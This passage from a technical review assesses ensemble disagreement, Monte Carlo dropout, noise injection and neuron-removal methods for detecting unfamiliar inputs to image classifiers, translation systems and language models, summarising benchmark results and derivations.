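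One method in both versions of OpenOOD gives a network several output heads and trains them to disagree on sample OOD images. In the first version, its AUROC on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 was 0.257, so it usually scored familiar images as more unfamiliar than the OOD ones. Yang and colleagues had not tuned it for the OOD images they supplied. In the update, with different OOD training images, it reached 0.910. On CIFAR-100, however, its near-OOD AUROC was still below the plain baseline's, at 0.771 against 0.803. Training heads to disagree on one set of unfamiliar images evidently does not guarantee that they will disagree on another.

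Benchmark scores also depend on which familiar images the test includes. When Zhang and colleagues added distorted or restyled photographs of known categories and counted them as familiar, the baseline's near-OOD score on ImageNet fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other detectors' scores fell by more than 0.1. An operator of a language model would face the same problem if customers started to phrase routine requests in a new way, because the detector could flag the new phrasing as readily as a new use of the model.

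Ensembles also score lower on difficult near-OOD images, which look close to the training data but have a different meaning. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported significantly lower AUROC on these images than on the usual test sets for every network type and detector it covered, including the entropy of five-member deep ensembles.

### What disagreement adds to a single network's uncertainty

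As mentioned earlier, Abe and colleagues found that disagreement does little to explain why ensembles give better uncertainty estimates on shifted data. They used a measure of uncertainty that splits exactly into two parts. For a prediction p with probabilities p_c for the possible classes, let

U(p) = 1 − Σ p_c².

This is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For M members with average prediction p̄,

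U(p̄) = V + (1/M) Σ U(p_m),

where V is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. V measures disagreement, and the second term is the average uncertainty of the members. If two members predict 90/10 and 10/90, U(p̄) is 0.5, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the average uncertainty.

Abe and colleagues tested five-member ensembles of ten network types trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Their shifted data included new photographs of the same categories, some from a different source, and distorted versions of the original photographs. The ensemble members disagreed more on the shifted data, as earlier work had found.

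They then compared familiar and shifted photographs on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If shift caused disagreement that was not reflected in any single network's uncertainty, the members should still have disagreed more on the shifted photographs. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points, or not statistically significant, across all the networks and datasets. The members disagreed more on shifted data almost entirely because it contained more photographs about which they were individually uncertain.

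This has a direct consequence for a detector. Write A for the average uncertainty of the members. If V has the same distribution at each value of A for familiar and shifted inputs, then

P(V, A | shifted) / P(V, A | familiar) = P(A | shifted) / P(A | familiar).

The left side measures how strongly A and V together favour "shifted" over "familiar", and the right side does not depend on V. An operator who knew A would therefore learn nothing more about the shift from V. The equality held only approximately in the experiments. A is also an average over five networks, so an ensemble may still give a steadier score than a single member.

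All the shifted photographs belonged to categories that the networks knew, so the finding does not cover new categories, which make up the near-OOD and far-OOD sets in OpenOOD. Disagreement between plausible models could still be useful in principle, since Abe and colleagues show in an appendix that exact Bayesian inference gives higher variance on unfamiliar data, even after accounting for noise in the observations. They conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true samples from the posterior.

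In their second experiment, they compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had nearly the same overall Brier score. For each photograph, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one small network. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on shifted ones. Since the variance V equals the average improvement in Brier score from ensembling, these correlations suggest that high disagreement tends to mark the inputs on which a better single network would also improve. The 2026 scaling results of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues are relevant to the same question in language models.

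This finding and a 2019 result that seems to contradict it can both be right, because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well. In the 2019 study, Ovadia and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 networks by doubling the number of filters and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion. They took this as evidence that the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. But a larger network does not always perform better, and one that doesn't cannot replace an ensemble.

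The same pattern appeared in accuracy. A network's accuracy on familiar photographs predicted its accuracy on shifted ones, and the relationship was the same for single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, including ensembles that mixed architectures. The OpenOOD results fit this explanation too. On CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than the single network did, and it also classified more of the familiar ones correctly (80.5% against 77.1%).

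Anyone deciding whether to pay for an ensemble should therefore compare it with the best single model that the same money could buy. Abe and colleagues still consider an ensemble a simple and reliable way to improve a network, because training a single model to match it is not always straightforward. But they found only practical reasons like this to prefer an ensemble. An ensemble of complete models compares especially poorly for a frontier developer, who could spend the money for extra copies on a more capable model. The ensemble would have to justify its cost by detecting new kinds of input, which these experiments did not test.

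### Disagreement over a generated sequence

A classifier makes one prediction per input, but a language model may generate hundreds of tokens. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) introduced a way to measure an ensemble's disagreement over a whole output. It applied the method to translation and speech recognition, where models also generate one token at a time.

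The simplest approach uses the mutual information at each position. All the members receive the same input x and the same tokens generated so far, and each gives probabilities for the next token. If I_l is the mutual information at position l and the output has L tokens, the score is

(1/L) Σ I_l.

The score takes little extra compute, because the ensemble already computes these probabilities to generate its output. But the tokens come from the averaged prediction, and the members might have generated different ones on their own. The score therefore does not converge to the mutual information between whole outputs, however many outputs the operator samples.

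An exact calculation would have to cover every possible output. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹² outputs of 20 tokens. Sampling from each member separately would give an estimate, but at extra cost. Malinin and Gales instead introduced the reverse mutual information, which they can estimate from outputs of the averaged model. For an output y, the estimate is

R(y) = (1/M) Σ (1/L) ln [P̄(y | x) / P_m(y | x)],

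where P_m is the probability that member m gives to the whole output and P̄ is the probability under the averaged model. The term for one member can be negative, but R(y), which averages over the members, cannot.

The ordinary mutual information is the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the averaged prediction, and the reverse version swaps the two distributions. The reverse version increases more when a member gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under the average. If two members predict 90/10 and 10/90, the ordinary version is 0.53 bits and the reverse version is 0.74 bits. If they predict 99/1 and 1/99, the ordinary version is 0.92 bits and the reverse version is 2.33 bits.

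An operator has to choose whether to divide these scores by output length. Dividing can hide disagreement over a single decisive token, such as the name of the tool that a model is about to call, while not dividing flags long replies even when the disagreements are small. Suppose two members agree on every token of a three-token output except the second, to which one gives a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The averaged model gives it 0.5. The average of ln(0.5/0.8) and ln(0.5/0.2) is 0.22, and dividing by three tokens gives R = 0.074. If the same disagreement occurs once in a 300-token output, R falls to 0.0007. Without the division, a routine 300-token output with a disagreement of 0.01 at every position would total 3, far above the short output's 0.22.

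Dividing by length nearly always improved detection in the experiments. With an English-to-German system, it raised the AUROC of the reverse mutual information from 0.921 to 0.965 for sentences with shuffled words, and from 0.664 to 0.750 for transcripts of spoken English. The exception was French input, where it lowered the AUROC from 0.877 to 0.796. Malinin and Gales suggest that longer French sentences were more likely to contain a token on which the members disagreed strongly, and that averaging hid this disagreement.

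Detection also depended on how the outputs were weighted. Translation systems usually find their output by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs at each step and ends with a short list of candidates. Malinin and Gales computed the score for each candidate and averaged the scores, weighting each candidate in proportion to its probability raised to the power 1/T. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.004, the second gets a weight of about 1% with T = 1 and about 39% with T = 10. The higher T improved detection in translation, perhaps because a sentence has several good translations, but worsened it in speech recognition, where there is only one right transcript.

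How an ensemble averages its members' probabilities can also change the result. It can average them separately at each token, or it can average the probabilities of whole outputs, which gives more weight at each position to members that assigned higher probability to the earlier tokens. For shuffled English, the AUROC of the per-token mutual information was 0.967 with token-by-token averaging and 0.721 with whole-output averaging.

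### Foreign sentences and shuffled words

Malinin and Gales trained ten large Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, for each of two translation tasks, starting each model from different random weights. The familiar inputs were English news sentences. The unfamiliar inputs were transcripts of spoken English, news sentences with their words shuffled, and French or German sentences, which a system built to translate from English should never receive. The table gives the AUROC for three scores, each computed from five candidate translations.

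| System and unfamiliar input | Entropy | Per-token mutual information | Reverse mutual information of whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German: spoken English | 0.660 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| English to German: shuffled English | 0.829 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| English to German: French | 0.271 | 0.652 | 0.796 |
| English to German: German | 0.408 | 0.761 | 0.892 |
| English to French: spoken English | 0.654 | 0.791 | 0.836 |
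| English to French: shuffled English | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| English to French: French | 0.572 | 0.881 | 0.948 |
| English to French: German | 0.131 | 0.389 | 0.678 |

Disagreement beat entropy in every row, often by a wide margin. These results support disagreement much more strongly than the image results do. Translation has high aleatoric uncertainty because many wordings are correct, and entropy includes that uncertainty while disagreement largely leaves it out. A general assistant can also answer most requests in many acceptable ways, so disagreement might have a similar advantage there.

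When the systems received French or German, they often copied the input into the output with high confidence. Entropy was then lower than on ordinary English, which explains the scores below 0.5. The worst case was German input to the English-to-French system, where even per-token mutual information scored below chance because the ensemble members largely agreed on the copying. Reverse mutual information recovered some of the signal when it used several candidate translations (AUROC 0.678), but not when it used only the best one (0.392).

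Malinin and Gales confirmed the cause by supplying the output themselves. To prevent copying, they gave the English-to-German system German sentences and measured its uncertainty about the corresponding English sentences. Entropy then had an AUROC of 0.983 and per-token mutual information had one of 0.994. When the supplied output was a copy of the German input, the figures fell to 0.224 and 0.587. The same unfamiliar input could therefore be very easy or very hard to detect, depending on the output. A language model could present a similar problem if it responded simply and confidently to inputs it could not handle, such as by repeating the user's text or giving a stock reply.

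Unfamiliar inputs were easier to detect in speech recognition. Ensembles of six networks trained on recordings of people reading books detected recordings of meetings with an AUROC of about 0.95 to 0.98, and French speech with more than 0.99. For noisier readings from the same collection, the AUROC was only about 0.77. Entropy did about as well as disagreement. Malinin and Gales point out that a recording carries information about the speaker, the room and the background noise, whereas a translation system receives only a string of tokens. A text-based language model also receives only tokens.

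Different scores were best for finding unfamiliar inputs and for finding bad outputs. Malinin and Gales ranked translations by uncertainty and measured how well the ranking matched their quality, on a scale where 0% is uninformative and 100% is perfect. For English to German, an entropy estimate for the whole output scored 45.8%, and reverse mutual information scored 28.9%. Reverse mutual information measures disagreement within the ensemble, which leaves out uncertainty that comes from the task itself and can also lead to mistakes. An operator who wants reviewers to catch both new uses and errors may need two scores.

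There is less evidence for dropout in generated text. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, trained a German-to-English Transformer with dropout and gave it Dutch sentences instead of German ones, a fairly subtle change because the two languages share many words. Their new measure of uncertainty for long outputs could identify the Dutch sentences when used with dropout.

Malinin and Gales describe the measure as a comparison of finished translations. Each member, or each dropout pass, writes its own best translation, and a standard measure of word overlap called BLEU compares every pair. For M translations y₁ to y_M, the score is

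(1 / M(M − 1)) Σ (100 − BLEU(y_m, y_q))²,

summed over all ordered pairs of different translations. A BLEU of 100 means that two translations are identical, so the score is zero if all of them are. It needs no access to the probabilities, which would suit an operator who can see only a model's text. However, two translations with the same meaning but different wording count as disagreement, and longer outputs have more chances to differ. It also requires a complete output from every member.

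When Malinin and Gales tried this score on their English-to-German ensemble, it did worse than the reverse mutual information on all three kinds of unfamiliar input. Its AUROC was 0.651 for spoken English, 0.808 for shuffled English and 0.468 for French. Their ensemble used separately trained networks, so these figures do not show how well the score works with dropout. Xiao and colleagues' model had also learned during training to work with units missing, an advantage a model lacks if dropout is added only after training.

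## Does Monte Carlo dropout work on large models trained without dropout?

Developers generally pretrain large language models without dropout, so an operator who wants to use Monte Carlo dropout has to add dropout after pretraining. The predictions will still vary, but the Bayesian argument for treating that variation as a measure of the model's uncertainty no longer applies.

### Why developers stopped using dropout

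Dropout limits overfitting, which is mainly a risk when a network sees the same examples many times. A large language model usually goes through its pretraining text only once, so it overfits very little. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that the share of units dropped fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and that the paper on LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, mentions no dropout. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) also notes that many popular language models do not include dropout.

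Liu, Bauer and Manning then tested whether dropout would have helped. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. Models pretrained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT answered questions better after fine-tuning. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was still worse than not using it at all. A developer who brought dropout back to get a warning signal would therefore probably get a slightly worse model, although the models tested were far smaller than frontier models.

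Fine-tuning is different because it often repeats a small dataset several times. Liu, Bauer and Manning kept dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT, even the versions pretrained without it.

### What the spread means when dropout comes later

Gal and Ghahramani's argument applies to a network trained to minimize the loss averaged over many random selections of dropped units. Pretraining without dropout minimizes only the loss of the complete network, so it does not optimize the network to perform well with units dropped.

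The linear unit from earlier shows the difference. Suppose the two inputs are equal in every training example and the target is three times their value. Any two weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly. The table gives the variance across dropout passes for the input (1, 1), with a keep probability of 0.9 and the usual version of dropout, which divides surviving inputs by 0.9.

| Weights | Prediction of the complete unit | Variance across passes |
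|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 10 and −7 | 3 | 16.6 |

With squared error, the average loss under dropout equals the error of the average prediction plus this variance, so training with dropout favors the first row. Training without dropout favors none of the three rows, unless weight decay or the starting weights happen to favor one. The variance can then differ by a factor of 33 between units that make identical predictions on all the training data. The variance measures how sensitive the unit is to dropout, which depends partly on how training happened to distribute the prediction across the weights.

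A large network trained without dropout may be especially sensitive to dropout applied at inference. Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact, and that knowledge is more localized without it. Consistent with this, one editing method changed facts more successfully in the models trained without dropout, though a second method showed no difference.

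Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, added dropout to already trained networks that predict numbers. They expected only a narrow range of dropout rates to be useful, because high rates make the predictions inaccurate and low rates hardly vary them. On eight standard datasets, small networks with added dropout did as well as or better than networks trained with it, partly because training such small networks with dropout made them underfit. When a larger network counted people in crowd images, its error grew exponentially at ordinary dropout rates, so they used rates between 0.001 and 0.01.

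At such low rates the variance is far smaller than the real errors. Ledda and colleagues correct this by multiplying every variance by a constant,

C = (1/N) Σ (y_n − ŷ_n)² / σ_n²,

which they compute from N validation examples with known answers. This made the uncertainty much more realistic on average. But multiplying every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot improve the AUROC or help an operator who sets the threshold from familiar scores. Ledda and colleagues left OOD detection for future work.

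Adding dropout to language models produces some variation in their predictions. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 to GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, which have about 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters, and ran three passes on each of 500 text sequences. The mutual information was above zero for every sequence, and the probability of the top token moved by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. However, any random damage to a model would make its predictions vary, so the result does not show that mutual information is higher where the model lacks knowledge. GPT2-XL is also an easier case than most current models because the GPT-2 models were pretrained with dropout.

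Running passes with dropout on can also lower accuracy. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 language models with up to about 355 million parameters to label statements true or false, then ran 100 passes on each of 200 test items. At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. The worst, a version of RoBERTa already specialized for answering questions, fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing.

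Caiado and Hahsler measured the average accuracy of single passes, which probably overstates the harm, since Monte Carlo dropout normally averages the predictions before choosing an answer. They also conclude that dropout damages memory much more than reasoning. At a dropout rate of 0.6, accuracy on factual questions fell from 79.2% to 53.3%, while accuracy on common-sense continuations stayed near 50%. But accuracy on the continuations was already at chance level without dropout (50.8%), so dropout could not be expected to lower it. They did not test OOD detection, and they describe the behavior of models with more than a billion parameters as an open question.

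### Dropout in adapters, and noise instead of dropout

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, offers a way to train with dropout without repeating the pretraining. It freezes a layer's original weights W₀ and adds a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, W₀ has 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. With dropout on the adapter's input h, the layer's output is

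W₀h + BA(z ∘ h)/p,

where z is a random list of zeros and ones and p is the keep probability. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which keeps this dropout on after fine-tuning, at a rate of 0.1, and averages ten passes.

The Bayesian reading is more defensible here because the adapter was trained with dropout. But the pretrained term W₀h isn't random, so the spread mostly reflects uncertainty about what the adapter learned from the fine-tuning data. If the adapter's correction is close to zero for an unfamiliar input, the passes will agree, even if the pretraining data contained little like it.

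Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the randomness to the ranks of the adapter. A rank-8 correction is a sum of eight simple matrices, and their method switches each one on or off at random, which gives 2⁸ = 256 versions of the layer. During fine-tuning it learns the probability q of keeping each part, with the penalty

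q ln(q/p₀) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p₀)]

for straying from a prior probability p₀. This is a KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, so it is finite, unlike the one in the original dropout derivation. Zhang, Ren and colleagues report excellent calibration without a loss of accuracy, using ten samples. Yet each probability is the same for every input, as in Concrete Dropout, and good calibration does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs score above familiar ones. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025), which also models uncertainty over ranks, similarly reports better calibration than most older methods, in a comparison that included dropout.

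Liu, Pourreza and colleagues avoided training altogether by adding random noise between 0 and 0.07 to the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat, in layers 20 to 32 of 32. This is roughly the same as shifting some of the model's biases, so they treat each noise sample as a draw from a distribution of plausible models centered on the real one. They use the same noise in all the selected layers because independent noise in each layer might cancel out.

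The researchers drew ten answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems and measured the entropy of the final answers. With ordinary random sampling, this entropy detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC of 0.716. Adding the noise raised this to 0.761, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. Entropy from noise alone correlated at only 0.58 with entropy from sampling alone, so the noise added information. However, the experiment measured errors on only one familiar kind of problem. The researchers also set the width of the noise themselves, regardless of how much training data the model had on a subject. As with added dropout, the spread shows how easily small disturbances change the model's answers, so the method works only if answers change more on unfamiliar subjects.

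An operator could also leave the large model unchanged and use dropout in a small model that checks its output. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a version of DeBERTa to detect claims that a source text does not support. Twenty dropout passes raised its accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, but its AUROC only from 0.977 to 0.978. On biomedical claims, without further training, the AUROC of a single pass fell to 0.515, close to chance, so inputs can be unfamiliar to the checker too. They did not report whether the dropout spread rose on these claims, though a rise would have been a useful warning.

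### What repeated passes cost

Monte Carlo dropout with T passes takes about T times the computation of a single pass. Running the passes in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the memory they need. As a language model generates text, it caches intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Ten replies sampled the ordinary way can share one cache for the prompt. With dropout throughout the network, each pass computes different keys and values, so it needs its own cache.

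For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, the cache takes

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 megabytes

per token at the usual 16-bit precision. A prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 2.1 gigabytes, and ten dropout passes take 21, which is more than the model's own weights (about 13.5). Noise that starts in layer 20 is cheaper because the passes can share the keys and values of the first 20 layers. That reduces the total for the prompt to about 9 gigabytes. Newer models often have smaller caches per token, but they also accept much longer prompts.

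The compute required also depends on what the operator compares. Scoring one finished reply takes T passes over the same text, whereas generating a separate reply each time takes T full generations. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies Monte Carlo dropout as a high-cost method that needs full training and access to the model's internals. Customers who can only reach a model through a provider's interface cannot use Monte Carlo dropout, or any other form of added noise, unless the provider offers it.

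### A test on program code

In *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared dropout and ensembles on CodeLlama-7B, a language model for programming. They fine-tuned it on Java code for two tasks: predicting a hidden token and predicting a function's name from its body. For dropout, they used ten passes at a rate of 0.1. For the ensemble, they used five models fine-tuned with different random seeds.

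Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble both slightly improved accuracy when the code changed over time, between projects and between authors. For token prediction on code from different dates, the average F1 score (which accounts for both missing and wrong parts of an answer) was 70.1% for the plain model, 71.8% with dropout and 71.6% with the ensemble.

For OOD detection, the familiar code came from a tool that finds duplicated code, and the unfamiliar code from a system for managing business software. The comparison also included a third method, mutation testing, which makes 100 damaged copies of the model and counts how many give a different answer from the original. The table gives the AUROC.

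| Score | Token prediction | Function naming |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, one model | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.726 | 0.678 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.643 | 0.619 |
| Copies with random noise on the weights | 0.772 | 0.754 |
| Copies with some weights shuffled | 0.783 | 0.738 |

Dropout beat the single model by 0.03 on one task and 0.08 on the other. The ensemble did worse than the single model on token prediction, whereas ensembles consistently beat dropout on the image benchmarks. This may be because the five models in the ensemble started from the same pretrained weights. Li, Chen and colleagues also used two other measures of detection, and overall they rated both dropout and the ensemble as no better than the single model.

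Simply damaging the weights gave the best AUROC on both tasks, so sensitivity to damage can be a useful sign of unfamiliar input, even though nobody derives the method from a posterior. But the damaged copies were poor at finding the model's mistakes, sometimes worse than the single model's confidence. The detection test also used only one pair of projects, so the ranking might change with another pair.

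The reported running times were 94 times the baseline for dropout, 50 times for the ensemble and 124 times for mutation testing. These figures are hard to compare. Ten passes should take about ten times as long as one, so most of the figure for dropout must come from how the researchers implemented dropout and counted its running time. The ensemble's figure includes only one epoch of fine-tuning per model, though the researchers trained each one for 100.

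### Removing neurons until the answer changes

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, explicitly use a model's sensitivity to losing neurons as the signal. They expect a specialized language model to store knowledge of its own field redundantly, so its answers in that field should survive the loss of more neurons than its answers outside it. Their "dropout tolerance" is the smallest fraction of a layer's neurons whose removal changes the answer.

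For each input, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes its normal answer, and the program lists the 30 most active neurons in one layer at the last token.
2. The program removes five of these neurons, then ten, and so on up to 30, and the model answers again each time.
3. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the new answer still means the same as the original.
4. When the meaning changes, the program records the score α = 1 − (neurons removed / neurons in the layer). A high score means that the answer was fragile.
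5. The program repeats this in layers 7, 15 and 22, converts each score to a p-value and merges the three.

One input can require up to 18 additional answers and as many judgments. The method also chooses what to remove deliberately, whereas Monte Carlo dropout drops units at random, so it does not sample from an approximate posterior.

The p-value compares the new score with the scores of n familiar inputs that the operator has set aside for calibration:

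p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as α, plus 1) / (n + 1).

If three of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, p is 4/100, or 0.04. The operator flags the input if p is below a threshold ε, such as 0.05.

This rule limits the false positive rate without any assumption about the model. If the new input is familiar, meaning it is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It gets a p-value of 0.04 or less only if it is among the top four, which happens 4% of the time, or less often if scores can tie. The bound would hold even if the scores were random numbers unrelated to the input, so it does not guarantee any detection rate. It also fails if familiar inputs drift away from the calibration set, which matters for live traffic.

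The three p-values come from the same input, so they are not independent. Vovk and Wang (2020) showed that twice the average of several valid p-values is also a valid p-value, no matter how the originals depend on each other. Gupta and colleagues use this result to merge the three. If the layers give 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, the average is 0.05 and the merged value is 0.10. The input then passes at a threshold of 0.05, although two of the layers would each have flagged it on their own.

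The tests used two medical models built on Llama 2: EYE-LLaMA, for eye care, and MentaLLaMA, for mental health. The unfamiliar inputs were questions about COVID-19 research (COVID-QA) and medical entrance exam questions (MedMCQA). The eye questions in MedMCQA were left out for EYE-LLaMA. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
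|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score α, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| p-value, layer 22 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote of three layers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Merged p-value | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The merged results are high, but the first two rows are puzzling. With a fixed calibration set, a higher score can never give a higher p-value, so ranking inputs by p-value should give almost the same AUROC as ranking them by score. The conversion alone cannot raise AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77. Some other difference between the two procedures must explain the increase, perhaps how they treat answers that never changed.

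All the baselines are variants of the same procedure, so the table does not show whether the method beats a simple score such as the model's own confidence. The question format may also have helped. Among the eye questions whose answers changed most easily, about 41% were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers changed only after more than 30 removals. MedMCQA is entirely multiple-choice. MentaLLaMA's familiar data are mostly long descriptions from social media, so short exam questions differ plainly in style, which makes this a far-OOD test. Because GPT-4o-mini decides when an answer has changed, its mistakes directly affect the score.

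The false-alarm bound held for EYE-LLaMA at every threshold tested, up to 0.5, but MentaLLaMA exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough. The method's handling of unchanged answers could also contribute. In layer 22 of EYE-LLaMA, 44% of answers to calibration questions stayed the same through all 30 removals. This leaves the layer's p-value undefined, so the method averages the p-values from only the remaining layers. An answer that never changes should count as strong evidence of familiarity, so leaving it out can lower the average. Vovk and Wang's result does not cover this omission.

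A different problem at low thresholds is that many inputs tie, because removing neurons in steps of five allows only six possible scores per layer. In one set of familiar eye questions, removing up to ten neurons from layer 15 changed 59% of the answers, so a new input whose answer changed only after ten neurons were removed would get a p-value of roughly 0.6 in that layer. To be flagged at a threshold of 0.05, an input needs an average p-value across layers below 0.025. No input can reach that if even a few percent of familiar answers change at the first step in every layer. The detector could then have a high AUROC and still flag almost nothing at a threshold low enough to keep the reviewers' workload manageable.

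The CodeLlama and medical tests used models of about 7 billion parameters, all fine-tuned for narrow tasks where the familiar data was clearly defined. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of Monte Carlo dropout, or of these substitutes for it, as an OOD detector on a frontier-scale general assistant.

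## What does disagreement reveal when the ensemble members are large language models?

An ensemble of language models does not need dropout, so a developer can build one from models trained in the ordinary way. The obstacle is the cost of the members. There are three main ways to get them, from the most expensive to the cheapest:

1. Independent pretraining runs start from different random weights and have only the training data in common.
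2. Late branches share a single run up to some checkpoint, after which each one continues on its own.
3. The members of a LoRA ensemble share all of pretraining and differ only in their adapters, each trained with its own random seed.

If M members share a fraction f of a training run, training them all takes as much compute as f + M(1 − f) full runs. Five independent models take five runs, five that branch halfway take three, and a LoRA ensemble takes little more than one. Sharing reduces only the training compute, because each member still has to process every prompt the operator wants to score. A LoRA ensemble keeps one copy of the pretrained weights in memory, but its members generally can't share cached keys and values, for the same reason that dropout passes can't.

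Some developers already have an older release that can serve as a second ensemble member. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired models of similar size from two generations of the open-weight Qwen family, and also paired DeepSeek-V3 with V3.1, which have 671 billion parameters each. The models in such a pair may disagree because the newer one learned from better or later data, so their disagreement is harder to interpret than disagreement between two models trained the same way.

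### Visible errors and shared errors

As described earlier, part of a language model's loss is irreducible, and the rest reflects what the model has failed to learn. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split this reducible part in two by comparing the members of an ensemble with their pooled prediction. To pool M predictions, they multiply the members' probabilities for each token, take the M-th root and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If L̄ is the average loss of the members, L_pool the loss of the pooled prediction and E the irreducible loss, then

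L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

The first term on the right, which the paper calls the visible part, is the loss that pooling removes. It measures disagreement because it is zero when the members agree and grows as they diverge. The second term, which the paper calls invisible, is the error that remains after pooling. Disagreement does not reveal it.

For two members with predictions p₁ and p₂, the visible part for one token is −log₂ Σ √(p₁p₂), summed over the possible tokens. An operator can compute it for a live prompt without knowing the right answer. The invisible part depends on the true probabilities, which nobody has. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the correct one is always A, so that E is zero:

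| Probability of A from the two members | Average loss (bits) | Visible part (bits) | Invisible part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| 80% and 20% | 1.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 20% and 20% | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |

When both members assign A a probability of only 20%, they are badly wrong, but their disagreement is zero. In real models, shared errors can come from limited model size, gaps in their shared training text, or the training method. The gaps matter most when the deployment context is unfamiliar.

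### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts using 96 passages of web text collected in August 2026, so the models are less likely to have trained on them. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi are openly released model families with several training runs at each size. The Qwen pairs mix two generations.

Disagreement fell roughly as N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.12 and 0.20 in the public families. A model ten times larger therefore shows about 63% to 76% as much disagreement. The invisible part fell faster. The table shows the fitted laws applied to a tenfold increase in size and extrapolated to models with a trillion parameters.

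| Model family | Visible part kept | Invisible part kept | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 63% | 52% | 19% (range 12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 69% | 57% | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 70% | 55% | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 76% | 53% | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 63% | 47% | 20% (11–25%) |

Only about 5% to 15% of the reducible error showed up as disagreement in the measured runs. In the Delphi family, that share rose from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion. As the models grow, then, they disagree less, but their disagreement better represents what they don't know. Even in the most favorable projection, though, more than half of the reducible error at a trillion parameters would not show up as disagreement.

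Whether the visible share grows with model size depends on the estimate of the irreducible loss. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, and the ranges in the table come from varying it between 0.260 and 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any tested model reached. If the true value were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the model family, the visible share would fall with size instead. The law for disagreement itself does not need this estimate.

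A developer who replaces a model with a much larger one should set a new threshold, because the old one would flag fewer inputs.

In small models that the researchers trained themselves, disagreement hardly changed beyond about 25 bytes of training text per parameter, or once the context was longer than a few dozen tokens. These results make it less likely that an enormous training set would eliminate disagreement among language models, a possible implication of Li and colleagues' argument about familiar data.

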